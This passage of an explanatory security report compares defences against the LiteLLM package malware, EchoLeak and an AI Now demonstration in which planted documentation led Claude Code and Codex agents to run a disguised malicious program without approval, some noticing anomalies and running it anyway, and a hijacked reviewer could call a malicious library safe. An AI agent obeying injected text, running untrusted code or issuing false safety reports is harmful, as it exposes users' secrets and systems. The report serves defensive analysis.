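The infected LiteLLM packages collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. On some systems, they also tried to install a backdoor and spread to other machines. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents, received version 1.82.8 through a plugin in a coding tool. Its engineers noticed the malware because a bug made it keep starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, it might have stayed hidden for longer.

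Published figures differ on how long the attack lasted. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The number of downloads isn't the number of infected companies, since one company can download a package many times. It is safer for an investigation to cover the longer period. LiteLLM tells users to check installations up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first infected version appeared.

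LiteLLM also published scripts from its users that search old job logs for the infected versions. These scripts can miss victims in two ways. By default, they search only until 12:44 UTC, although users can change this. They also skip jobs whose logs they can't retrieve, so a job with a deleted log looks the same as an unaffected one.

Pinning packages to exact versions would have stopped the attack at installation, as it did for users of LiteLLM's official Docker image. FutureSearch found that 88 percent of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM allowed an infected version. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that blocks packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the infected versions on any of the published timelines. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because the delay would otherwise leave known flaws open.

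A scheduled rebuild from a stored image with verified packages would have removed the backdoor, but one that fetched the newest packages that morning would have installed it.

Keeping real credentials outside the instances would have left the malware less to steal. Restricting outgoing connections would also have blocked the unfamiliar addresses it used. However, if the related Trivy malware failed in its first attempt to send out stolen data, it tried to publish the data in the victim's own GitHub account, and many companies would have permitted connections to GitHub.

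None of these measures can recover secrets that an attacker has already taken. FutureSearch points out that the stolen secrets stayed valid until their owners replaced them, even after PyPI removed the packages.

### AI Now's demonstration against code reviewers

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a 2026 demonstration against agents that check other people's code for security flaws. The researchers added misleading documentation and a disguised malicious program to a copy of an open-source library. They then asked two coding agents to test the library's security:

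- Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8;
- OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5.

Both agents ran in modes where a classifier approves actions it rates as safe, so that the user doesn't have to. The agents mistook the malicious program for part of the security check and ran it without asking for approval. The researchers had designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files didn't belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway.

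A detector that looks for unusual actions might well have missed this, because running a security tool is a normal part of a security review. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the code contained prompt injections, neither model found them.

AI Now reports that the attack worked "numerous times" but gives no success rate. The tests didn't include Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work on a current model.

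The researchers conclude that sandboxes aren't sufficient and cite flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, but they didn't try to escape from one. An attacker would need a second flaw to get from the sandbox to the host, so a disposable virtual machine without credentials or network access would still have limited the damage considerably. AI Now, like NVIDIA, warns of approval fatigue, but its recommendation is stricter. It says an agent that reads untrusted data should not be able to run arbitrary code or access security-critical systems.

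An agent that could only read files wouldn't have run the program, but it also couldn't have tested the library by running it.

### Where each defence would have worked

Nobody has repeated these three attacks with every defence in place, so the table gives estimates based on how the attacks worked.

| Defence | EchoLeak | LiteLLM packages | AI Now demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and classifiers | Failed to block the email | No effect, because there was no injection | Failed to block the program |
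| Least privilege | Limits the documents Copilot can retrieve | Limits the files and secrets the malware can reach | Stops the program if the agent can only read files |
| Separating untrusted text from decisions | Stops private data from entering an outside address | No effect | Stops the documentation from choosing what to run |
| Sandbox with restricted connections | Stops the leak if no permitted address can forward it | Can stop the theft when data leaves | Contains the program, unless the sandbox has a flaw |
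| Separate secrets, kept outside the instance | No effect | Leaves few useful keys to steal | Leaves few useful keys to steal |
| Scheduled reinstallation | No effect | Removes the malware if the image is clean | Removes the program after it has run |
| Controls on shared memory | Only removing the email prevents a repeat | No effect | No effect |
| Logs outside the agent | Help trace the data after the leak | Help find the affected machines | Show which program the agent ran |
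| Decoy credentials | Raise an alarm if the thief finds and tries one | Raise an alarm if the thief tries one | Raise an alarm only if a real attacker steals and tries one |

No row of the table covers one kind of damage in AI Now's scenario. Without using any credentials or forbidden tools, a hijacked reviewer can report that a malicious library is safe. If the company installs the library on that advice, its malicious code runs outside the reviewer's sandbox, on whatever machine uses the library. AI Now therefore advises against using such agents' reports for security-critical decisions, so someone else would have to check the library independently.
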